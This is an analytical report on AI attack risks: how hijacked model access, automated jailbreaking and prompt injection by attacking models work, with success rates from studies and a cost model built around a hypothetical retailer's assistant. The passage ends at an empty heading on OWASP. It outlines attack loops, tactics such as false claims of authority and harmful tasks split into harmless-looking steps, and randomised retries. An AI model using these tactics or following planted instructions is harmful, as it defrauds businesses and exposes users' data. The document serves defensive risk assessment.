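- The third connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with instructions meant to stop it refusing to take websites' code apart. The messages that Zenity Labs captured were only tests.

Security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest scanners but none of the three addresses. Blocking addresses with a bad reputation would have stopped much of the scanning but missed the people with the most worrying plans.

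Symantec, another security company, found an agent designed specifically for exposed models. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the agent's operators sent its full instructions to a honeypot in the summer of 2026. The agent was to look for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The prompt included a jailbreak that presented reading secret files as routine programming. The honeypot didn't carry out the instructions, so the capture shows what the operators intended but not whether the agent worked.

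This is worse for the model's owner than a stranger using the model for free help with homework. If the attacker had used the retailer's test server to plan the attack on the auction site, investigators might have traced part of it to the retailer. The engineer would have had little to show them unless the server logged its prompts.

The same market can also supply attackers whose targets have no AI systems. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks of all kinds. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that hacking software is widely available and attackers can combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency said that the weaknesses these attackers exploited weren't new. It named resold access as one reason the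 attackers' costs have fallen, but its warning didn't cover how often they target LLM applications.

Stolen access also lets an attacker make more attempts. When an attacker uses the retailer's key, the retailer pays the bill and risks being banned, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key when that one stops working.

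## How well do AI models attack other AI systems?

The agents that Zenity Labs and Symantec caught were meant to break into ordinary websites. A model can attack another model in much the same way, by writing a message, reading the reply and trying again. In experiments, this worked well against many models but poorly against a few. The results also depend on how researchers counted successes and how much help they gave the attacker.

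### The attack loop

An automated attacker proposes an attack, tries it on the target, scores the response and revises the attack. Let g be the attacker's goal and D the record of earlier attempts. On attempt k, the attacker A writes some text x, the target T gives a response r, and a judge J gives the response a score z:

xₖ = A(g, Dₖ₋₁),  rₖ = T(xₖ),  zₖ = J(g, rₖ)

The software adds all three results to the record and starts again, until an attempt succeeds or the attempt budget runs out.

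Suppose an attacking model asks the retailer's assistant to refund a kettle bought six months ago. The assistant refuses because the returns period has ended. The attempt scores zero, but the refusal shows which rule blocked it, so the attacker's next message gives a reason to waive that rule. A persistent customer would do the same, but software can hold many such conversations at once.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested an attacking model against one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Given the same number of attempts, the attacker succeeded more often when it saw the target's response to each attack before writing the next than when it wrote every attack independently. The advantage was largest when it had many attempts.

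### From gradient search to research agents

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) point out in *AUTORISE* that automated attacks differ in what the software searches over. Early methods searched over tokens. Zou and colleagues, for example, searched for jailbreak strings using gradients, which are calculated from a model's weights and indicate how changing the text would change the output. The resulting strings were often gibberish, which a filter can detect.

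Later methods had one language model rewrite a request in ordinary language until another model complied. This required no access to the target's weights, and the messages looked much more like normal conversation. Some systems kept a library of strategies that had worked, and others trained the attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks.

The newest attackers are research agents, which are coding agents that edit the program that generates the attacks, run it, study the failures, and keep changes that improve the score. Gautam and colleagues tested an agent against GPT-4.1 over 30 rounds and varied how much of the program it could edit. In the later rounds, 46% of attempts succeeded when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. In *Claudini* (2026), research agents improved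 on existing attack algorithms but relied heavily on a library of human-written methods.

### What the 97% counts

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reports the best-known result on models attacking models. In the study, four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tried to jailbreak nine widely used models. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. In each conversation, the attacker received written instructions and one of 70 harmful requests, then had ten turns with the target without further human help.

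GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also among the nine targets, so they helped score their own replies. The headline success rate was 97.14%.

The 97% figure means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring reply in at least one of 36 conversations, one for each pairing of the four attackers and nine targets. It doesn't mean that 97% of conversations succeeded, or that any single target answered 97% of the requests.

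The rates for individual targets are more informative. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply:

| Target | Requests answered with the top score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Even these rates combine the results of four attackers, so someone using only one of them would succeed less often. Most individual replies scored well below the maximum. Cybercrime requests produced top-scoring replies most often, 7.9% of the time, and drug requests least often, 2.3% of the time. These lower figures understate the danger, however, because the attackers deliberately began with harmless messages and may need only one good answer.

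The conversations made a difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to only 4.3% of them. They attribute the attackers' success to reasoning ability, because DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, drew out only four top-scoring replies in 900 when it attacked with the same instructions.

Reasoning ability alone didn't make a model an effective attacker, though. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, got top-scoring replies to only 13% of requests across all nine targets, compared with 71–90% for the other three attackers. It often revealed its tactics to the target or acted as if its job was to prevent the jailbreak.

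The scores are a reasonably reliable measure of how harmful the replies looked. On a sample of 100 replies, the judges' average ratings closely matched the three researchers' ratings. But the researchers could check only some of the answers for accuracy.

The targets were also models in use in 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The study is good evidence that models can carry out this kind of attack, but its success rates are a poor guide to current products.

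### Attacks on coding agents

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with access to tools in *Agent Hacks Agents*. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their targets were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running three open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) instead of Claude or GPT models. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well Claude or GPT models would have resisted the attacks.

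The attacking agent had to state why an attack should work, and what would prove it wrong, before writing the attack. For example, it might propose that the target accepts a claim to own an account in place of proof. If the target checks who owns the account, the explanation is wrong. The software kept an explanation only if at least three tests confirmed it, at least one of those tests was a successful attack, and

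(c + 1)/(n + 2) ≥ 0.6

where n is the number of conclusive tests and c the number of confirmations. Three confirmations and one refutation give 0.67, which is enough. Three confirmations and two refutations give 0.57, which isn't.

This process produced 117 explanations. The largest group (29) involved false claims of authorisation, and the next largest (23) involved splitting a harmful task into steps that look harmless. Both resemble tactics that dishonest customers already use on support assistants.

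Mao and colleagues then tested the explanations on cases that the attacker hadn't practised on, allowing one attempt per case. The attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. Success varied greatly between the three sets of tests. The ranges below show the averages for the two harnesses:

| Test | *Agent Hacks Agents* | Best other automated method | Attacks already published with the test |
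|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard: a user makes harmful requests over several messages | 75–77% | 59–64% | 55–65% |
| AgentDyn: someone plants instructions in content for shopping, coding or everyday tasks | 20–25% | 7–11% | 5–11% |
| DTap: both kinds of attack, in settings such as customer and medical records | 37–48% | 35–42% | 37–49% |

The published attacks in the last column make the result less impressive. Averaged in the same way, they succeeded 37% of the time, which is better than any of the five automated methods and only ten percentage points below the new method. On DTap, copying the published attacks would have worked slightly better than using the research agent. The agent's clearest advantage was with planted instructions in AgentDyn, where the published attacks rarely worked.

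Some of the improvement also came from using a stronger attacking model. Most of the rival methods ran on Qwen 3.7 Max. When Mao and colleagues ran their method on that model against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it tied the best rival on AgentHazard, at 70%, and led by one percentage point on DTap. It kept a clear lead only on AgentDyn, at 34% to 23%.

The target model also mattered. In AgentDyn, planted instructions worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 40% of the time and on the other two models 9–20% of the time. A retailer could therefore change its risk considerably by switching models, even with the same harness.

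### Stronger targets

The best closed models resist automated attacks much better than other models do. Gautam and colleagues collected 200 jailbreak prompts that their agent had developed against four weaker models. The prompts worked 91% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2 but 3% of the time on GPT-5.4. The agent then spent 150 rounds developing prompts against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, and the 200 best prompts from that run worked on GPT-5.4 12% of the time. That was far more often than prompts from eight existing collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests, none of which had a success rate above 1.4% on the same model.

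Target models from the same developer can differ just as widely. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), an automated attacker planted instructions for nine models to follow. On scenarios from the injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, it succeeded within ten attempts in 42.9% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.8% against Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages would fit a test of only 21 cases, with a single success against Opus 4.5.

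The software also succeeded against Sonnet on 28.6% of its first attempts, compared with an average of 1.0% for people in the contest. This comparison probably overstates the software's advantage, because the human average includes every experimental attempt by hundreds of people, while the software used attack strategies it had already learned.

A model with a low average failure rate can still have a serious weakness. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 11.4% of 945 contests, and Opus failed least often as a target, at 7.9%. But in a larger repeat of a scenario about protecting a secret, Opus revealed it in 30 of 60 contests, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini. In another scenario, involving made-up authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. The retailer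 would learn more from testing a model on refunds and customer addresses than from its average score.

### Stronger attackers

By autumn 2026, indirect prompt injection attacks reused from the injection contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker to test whether the models had learned to ignore planted instructions.

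The attacker consists of teams of agents working on the same problem. The agents share notes, see the best attempts so far and draw on strategies that worked in earlier runs. Each time an agent tests an attack, it receives a score and sees what the target did.

Kurakin and colleagues also changed the attacker's goal to an action that was unrelated to the user's request but usually harmless. In most earlier tests, the goal was obviously harmful, such as stealing data, so a model could pass by recognising the harm even if it was willing to follow planted instructions. In one of the 100 new scenarios, a user books a tutoring session and the planted text is meant to make the agent record somebody's vital signs. An attack counted as a success only if the agent used the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

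Even models that had seemed robust in public tests followed planted instructions when the strongest models attacked them. All the targets became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. This supports Hagendorff and colleagues' prediction that more capable models would become better at undermining other models' safety training. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash were particularly vulnerable, despite scoring well on tests of general ability.

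The test doesn't directly measure danger, because many of the actions would do no damage, the attacker got more feedback than most outsiders would, and the team switched off the protections that Google runs around its Gemini models. It is still highly relevant to the retailer, because a model trained to recognise theft may treat a refund as routine.

*SIR* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, and its results fit this explanation. Attempts to steal data succeeded in 20% of cases against Claude 4.6 and 10% against Claude 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Attempts to delete or alter files succeeded more often against all three. The test had only 50 cases in total, so the exact rates are uncertain.

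OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models. It trained against several defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with human attackers on scenarios from the same injection contest. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could test its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the humans. It also found working attacks against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and against a real vending machine run by AI.

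OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it describes as its most robust model against prompt injection up to that point. The most capable attack models may therefore make targets harder to attack, as long as developers have them before malicious users do. Unlike a customer, GPT-Red often had access during training to the probabilities that the target assigned to each token and to everything the target did after an attack.

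### What people still have to do

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make jailbreaking accessible to non-experts. Their experiment only partly supports this, because experts wrote detailed instructions for the attacking models on how to handle refusals and which kinds of persuasion to try, and refined them through extensive testing. When the researchers replaced these instructions with a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacking model didn't appear to succeed. The attacking models also added few persuasive techniques of their own.

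A non-expert with those instructions could probably have run the attack, but the researchers didn't publish them. Kurakin and colleagues say most developers of AI attackers also keep their code or models private because of the risk of misuse. The only open-source attacker they could reproduce had a very low success rate, even against older models. For now, an unskilled person can't simply download an attacker as strong as those in the best experiments.

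Research agents need preparation too. Gautam and colleagues gave theirs nine starting techniques, a program to score the results, and a guide that included tips for attacking the strongest models. Coding agents could probably do more of this themselves, but somebody would still have to be able to tell whether the setup worked.

Judging whether an attack succeeded is hard. Gautam and colleagues first used an existing set of scoring instructions, which often counted a reply as harmful when it merely discussed the topic. Only 66.5% of the successes reported this way matched human ratings. They then rewrote the instructions to count only replies that would help someone do harm, and the figure rose to 91.3%. With the original instructions, the agent would have spent much of its time improving attacks that didn't work.

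Software that seeks refunds can avoid this problem by using the payment itself as the score.

The attacker also has to choose a goal. Mao and colleagues took their goals from existing tests, which also specified where the attacker could place text. Models can help with this step. Hagendorff and colleagues had Grok 3 write the 70 harmful requests, then checked them by hand. At the retailer, a person could tell an agent to get as much money as possible, but would do better to give it a specific plan, such as having refunds sent to a new account.

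Finally, an attacker needs access to both an attacking model and the target. Cost is a small obstacle, since Gautam and colleagues spent about $116 on their two main runs and needed no special hardware. Getting banned is a bigger risk. Mao and colleagues avoided it by running every attack on a fresh copy of the target.

The attacking model may refuse to help. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation after recognising that it had jailbroken the target, citing ethical or safety concerns. The attacking model's provider can also monitor usage and ban customers who use the model to write attacks.

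### Attackers with their own models

Open-weight models remove that last obstacle. Anyone who downloads one can run it on their own machine, where no provider can see the prompts or close the account. They can also alter the model to refuse less, and the developer can't take back copies already downloaded.

An attacker can also practise on a downloaded model. Mao and colleagues found that explanations learned by attacking one model were, on average, 88% as successful against a second model as explanations learned on the second model itself. The figure varied between pairs of models, all of which were open-weight. Attacks may transfer much less well to a well-protected closed model, as Shukla and colleagues found with Grok.

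How useful open-weight models are as attackers depends on how far they trail closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI estimated an average gap of four months since January 2026.

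Neither index measures skill at attacking other models, and both comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies keep private. More directly, DeepSeek-R1, the most successful attacker in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, is an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Writing such attacks is a different skill from persuading a chatbot, but it shows that a freely available model can do demanding offensive work.

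If open-weight models stay three or four months behind closed ones, monitoring by closed-model providers will delay many attackers but not stop them. Running the largest open-weight models still takes expensive hardware, but an attacker can rent it or use a model that somebody has left exposed on the internet.

The retailer might also consider an open-weight model for its own assistant, to save money or keep customer data in-house. It should then test how well the model resists planted instructions, since the open-weight models that Kurakin and colleagues tested were capable enough for the work but easy to mislead.

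## How do repeated attempts and low costs change the risk?

An attack that usually fails can be a serious threat if the attacker can repeat it at low cost. A customer who makes five attempts at an improper refund may get nothing, while a program that makes thousands may get many refunds. How much repetition helps the attacker depends on how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts and on what each attempt costs.

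### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and k the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose, for illustration, that the retailer's assistant grants an improper refund on 0.1% of attempts:

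| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

When p is small, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−pk), so the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and k. If the retailer halves p, an attacker can cancel the improvement by making twice as many attempts.

### Unequal chances

The formula can be badly wrong when p is an average. Suppose there are ten kinds of improper refund, and the assistant grants one kind on 1% of attempts and never grants the other nine. The average is still 0.1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance of success over 1,000 attempts. But an attacker who picks one kind at random and tries it 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance, because nine of the ten kinds never work.

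For a given average success rate p, differences in vulnerability between targets always lower the chance of at least one success in k attempts on the same target. That chance ranges from p, when attempts always succeed against a few targets and never against the rest, to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, when every target is equally vulnerable. An attacker who can switch targets avoids this reduction. Picking a kind of refund at random before each of the 1,000 attempts brings the chance back up to 63%.

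Attackers who learn from their failures succeed more often than the formula predicts. Suppose an attacker's first 50 attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker then learns from the refusals an approach that works 2% of the time and uses it for the next 50. The chance of at least one success in the 100 attempts is 65%. With p measured during the first 50 attempts, the formula would give 9.5%.

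In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attackers that adapted to each one. Two of the defences add markers or repeat the user's request to keep the model on its task. Attacks from a fixed collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while a search program that revised its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not what it would cost.

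An attacker who practises on a downloaded model hides most of the attempts from the retailer. According to Nasr and colleagues, the automated search developed by Zou and colleagues sends about 256,000 queries to find one short string. The retailer would see only the few messages that contain the finished string, and each of those is much more likely to succeed if the string also works on the retailer's model.

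### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) is an early measurement of how success grows with the number of attempts. A program makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a forbidden request and sends it to the model, repeating this with new changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. The program doesn't use refusals to choose later changes, so the attacker needs only a simple script and a way to recognise a useful answer.

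In a test of 159 harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% when asked once in plain English, 41% within 100 altered attempts per request, and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 50% within 100 attempts and 89% within 10,000.

If every request had the same chance per attempt, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have risen above 99% after 1,000. The slower rise suggests that some requests were much harder to get answered than others. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described it well for many models:

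−log S = a × k⁻ᵇ

Here S is the share of requests answered after k attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The constant b, which determines how much extra attempts help, was similar for many models, while a varied widely. With b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves −log S. A model that answered 41% of requests after 100 attempts would then answer about 64% after 1,000 and 80% after 10,000, which is close to the 78% measured for Claude.

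A tester can use such a curve to estimate the effect of more attempts than the budget allows. When the team fitted curves to the first 1,000 text attempts, the predictions for 10,000 attempts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points and tended to underestimate the success rate on the most vulnerable models.

Over 500 attempts on three commercial models, randomly altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the same requests repeated unchanged. But an altered request that worked once succeeded again only about 20% of the time. Someone who copied it would need about five attempts on average, and might wrongly conclude after one or two failures that the model's developer had fixed the problem.

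These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date. The rates also include answers that gave only part of the information requested, although Hughes and colleagues say most answers were comprehensive.

### Attempt counts in system cards

Developers release many new models with a system card, a report on how they tested the model. System cards don't always show how an attacker's success rate rises with repeated attempts. In mid-2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared what four companies had reported about prompt injection. Anthropic gave success rates for several attempt counts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta published no figures by attempt count.

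The table compares rates for Anthropic's models with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | One attempt | More attempts, measured | More attempts, predicted |
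|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

Only the last three rows come from the same test, so only they allow a fair comparison between models. Every measured rate is below the prediction, although rounding could explain the difference for Fable 5.1. The gap is small after 15 attempts and large after 100 or 200. Other developers' models did much worse on the test in the last three rows. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

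An attack's success also depends on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but the attacks often worked when it operated a computer through the screen.

Anthropic also reports a test by the security company Gray Swan that shows how successful attacks were distributed across scenarios. Gray Swan trained an attacking program called Shade on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5, 2.68% of the attempts succeeded, and Shade succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, each would have had a 99.6% chance of at least one success, and Shade would probably have succeeded in all 40. In a separate test of computer use, five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. The average success rate would understate the risk to a retailer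 whose refund process resembled that scenario.

Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded on 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. The earlier rate of 2.68% therefore depended on the attacker as well as on Opus 5. When Anthropic switched on software that checks incoming content for planted instructions, the stronger attacker's rate fell to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The check would stop four-fifths of single attempts, but an attacker with 200 attempts would still succeed.

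Both tests favour the attacker. Shade had practised on the same scenarios, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't do this or make so many attempts, because repetition makes them easier to detect. Safety filters redirected many requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the results describe the product customers use, not Opus 5 alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

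A single average success rate does not show how much repeated attempts raise the risk. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections succeeded on an average of 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. If the chance is the same in every scenario, 15 independent attempts would give an attacker a 44% chance of at least one success. If injections always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest, retrying in the same scenario doesn't help, and the chance stays at 3.77%.

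Even a long run of failures doesn't prove an application is safe. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 injection attempts all failed. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each one's chance of success was probably below 0.05%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. But that limit applies only to attackers like the ones who took part. Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through, and advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

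### A million customers and one script

A retailer with many customers will see successful attacks even if each attacker has little chance. Suppose the support assistant has a million users, one in a thousand of them tries to misuse it, and each of those makes five attempts with a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 5 × 0.001 = 5

These numbers are invented, but one in a thousand is close to the share of résumés with hidden instructions in one dataset that Zhang and colleagues searched. Each person has only about a 0.5% chance of getting an improper refund, but there is a 99% chance that at least one person will get one from the retailer.

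Now suppose that one person writes a script that makes 50,000 attempts with the same chance of success. The expected number of successes is 50, ten times as many as from the thousand people typing their own messages. With refunds capped at $100, the retailer's expected loss rises from at most $500 to at most $5,000. If the assistant's model costs a cent per message, the retailer also pays $500 to process the script's attempts, nearly all of which fail.

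These averages hold even if some kinds of refund are easier to get than others, as long as p is the average over the attempts people actually make. But the outcomes may vary much more for the script than for the crowd. Suppose again that one kind of refund works 1% of the time and the other nine never work. A thousand people who each choose for themselves will get roughly five refunds. A script that sticks to one kind has a 90% chance of getting none and a 10% chance of getting about 500. The script's average is still 50, but a retailer that had set aside money for 50 refunds would be unprepared for 500.

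People in the crowd can also copy one another. Suppose one of the five successful customers posts the story online, and it works 20% of the time for the other would-be cheats. If each of the thousand makes five attempts, about 670 of them will get a refund.

A rate of 0.1% may also be far too low for refund requests. In tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, support agents failed in at least 12% of conversations, even when the simulated customers were given no tactics to use. At that rate, 5,000 conversations would produce 600 failures. Not all would be improper refunds, because the researchers also counted other mistakes.

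### The cost of a success

If each attempt costs the attacker c, then n attempts cost nc and produce np successes on average. Dividing the cost by the number of successes gives

cost per success = c/p

If each attempt costs 1 cent and p = 0.1%, a success costs $10 on average. The 1-cent figure is illustrative but realistic. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newer Fable model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, having the model read 500 tokens of conversation and write a 150-token message costs exactly 1 cent, though an attacker with a stolen key pays nothing.

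Model fees may not be the main expense. Suppose that opening a new customer account costs the attacker $1, perhaps for a working phone number, and that the retailer bans each account after 15 attempts. If A is the cost of an account and m the number of attempts it allows, then

cost per success = (c + A/m)/p

The account adds 6.7 cents to each attempt, so a success now costs about $77. Accounts make up $67 of that, so free access to a model would save the attacker only $10.

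The cost per success also falls once the attacker knows what works. If only one in ten kinds of refund is vulnerable, and attempts on that kind succeed 1% of the time, an attacker who chooses at random pays about $77 for the first success. The attacker can then target only that kind and pay less than $8 for each further refund. The retailer therefore has a strong reason to detect the first success quickly.

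### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money will continue only if the average gain from an attempt exceeds its cost. If v is the value of a success and F is the cost of preparing the attack, the expected profit from k attempts is

profit = k(pv − c − A/m) − F

With a refund worth $100, each attempt brings in 10 cents on average and costs 7.7 cents. If writing and testing the script takes $1,000 worth of the attacker's time, the script has to make about 43,000 attempts, using nearly 2,900 accounts, to break even. After 50,000 attempts, the retailer has lost up to $5,000 in refunds and the attacker has made a profit of only $167.

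Small changes would turn that profit into a loss. If the retailer banned accounts after ten attempts, each success would cost the attacker $110, more than the refund. The attacker would also lose money if converting each refund into usable money took a quarter of its value. But a method that doubled p would raise the profit on the same 50,000 attempts to more than $5,000.

Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the balance of gains and costs limits most online crime. Traditional threat models require a defender to stop every possible attack, which makes sense where security has to be very high. But criminals who attack ordinary internet users have limited gains and real costs, and they need to make a profit on average. Many technically possible attacks would not be profitable.

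### Attacks that scale

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley use the same reasoning to explain why most internet users escape harm each year despite weak security. Security engineers often think of a system as a chain that fails at its weakest link, which describes one determined attacker and one target well. Someone who attacks millions of people has to gain enough from the few with something worth stealing to make up for the combined effort of attacking them all.

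Their example is a bank customer whose security question asks for their dog's name. Knowing the name may occasionally get an attacker into the account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Spam is the standard example of a scalable attack. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's talk about the paper, notes that sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million, so the sender can profit even if only a tiny fraction of recipients respond. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth much more than average and whom they can identify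 in advance.

At the retailer, a planted review is a scalable attack. The rival seller writes one sentence, and every customer who asks about the kettle may get the altered recommendation without further work by the seller. Persuading a support agent was much harder to scale when a person had to conduct each conversation, but a script that runs a language model can now conduct one for a few cents.

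Cheaper labour could also make the attack in the dog's name example profitable. Suppose a name opens one account in 10,000 and each opened account yields $1,000, so a name is worth 10 cents on average. A criminal who spends $5 worth of time finding each name loses money, but one whose agent finds it on social media for 2 cents makes a profit. The figures are invented, and the bank may have other checks, but the example shows that a weakness that was safe to ignore can become dangerous when the cost of exploiting it falls.

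Small businesses could lose some protection for the same reason. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, describes a model from a 2025 paper by Carlini and others, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. An attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and writing the attack. Suppose an attacker can earn $20 from each of 100 customers of a small shop. The attack would lose money if it took $5,000 of an expert's time, but make money if it took $500 of computing. If costs fall this far, criminals no longer have to concentrate on software with millions of users.

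Targeted attacks remain a separate risk. Someone who wants a famous customer's home address may be willing to pay thousands of dollars for it, so a cost of $77 per success won't deter them. But this attacker can't switch to an easier victim. If the assistant never reveals that customer's record, more attempts won't help, whereas a refund thief can keep trying different requests until one works.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

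Pranksters don't need a success to cover its cost, because their reward may be a funny screenshot and they may enjoy the attempts themselves. The same is true of a former employee who wants to run up the retailer's bill. Some would-be thieves will also lose money because they overestimate their chances or buy a script that no longer works.

The number of attempts from such people depends on how many hear about an attack and find it amusing or satisfying to try. Suppose a popular post brings 20,000 visitors to the retailer's assistant and each sends five messages. If each message has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, about 100 will succeed, even if the same attack would be a waste of money for a professional thief.

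## How do existing security frameworks rank these threats?

Security teams often use published frameworks to compare threats, but the common ones take little account of how many people will try an attack or how often. STRIDE sorts threats by the kind of harm they do, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques, but neither ranks threats. DREAD gives each threat a risk score, and OWASP publishes one list of the ten most serious risks for LLM applications and another for agents.

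### Kinds of harm and known techniques

STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is a checklist. An engineer goes through a diagram of the system and asks at each point whether someone could cause one of six kinds of harm. At the retailer, the answers might include these:

| Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another customer to collect a refund |
| Tampering | A seller plants instructions in a review |
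| Repudiation | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the retailer kept no record of the chat |
| Information disclosure | The assistant reveals another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Long requests use up the month's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer gets the assistant to make a payment that only staff may approve |

STRIDE's questions are the same whether the attacker is a prankster or a professional thief, so it is good for finding threats but doesn't help in deciding which to expect. It also fits jailbreaks badly, since a customer who gets weapon instructions from a retailer's AI assistant hasn't stolen, altered or blocked anything that belongs to the retailer.

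MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS groups techniques for attacking AI systems by the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access or stealing data, and includes case studies of real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. An entry therefore shows that somebody has used or demonstrated a technique, but not that it is common or that a beginner could use it. The retailer's testers could use ATLAS to choose which attacks to try.

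### The OWASP ranking for 2026

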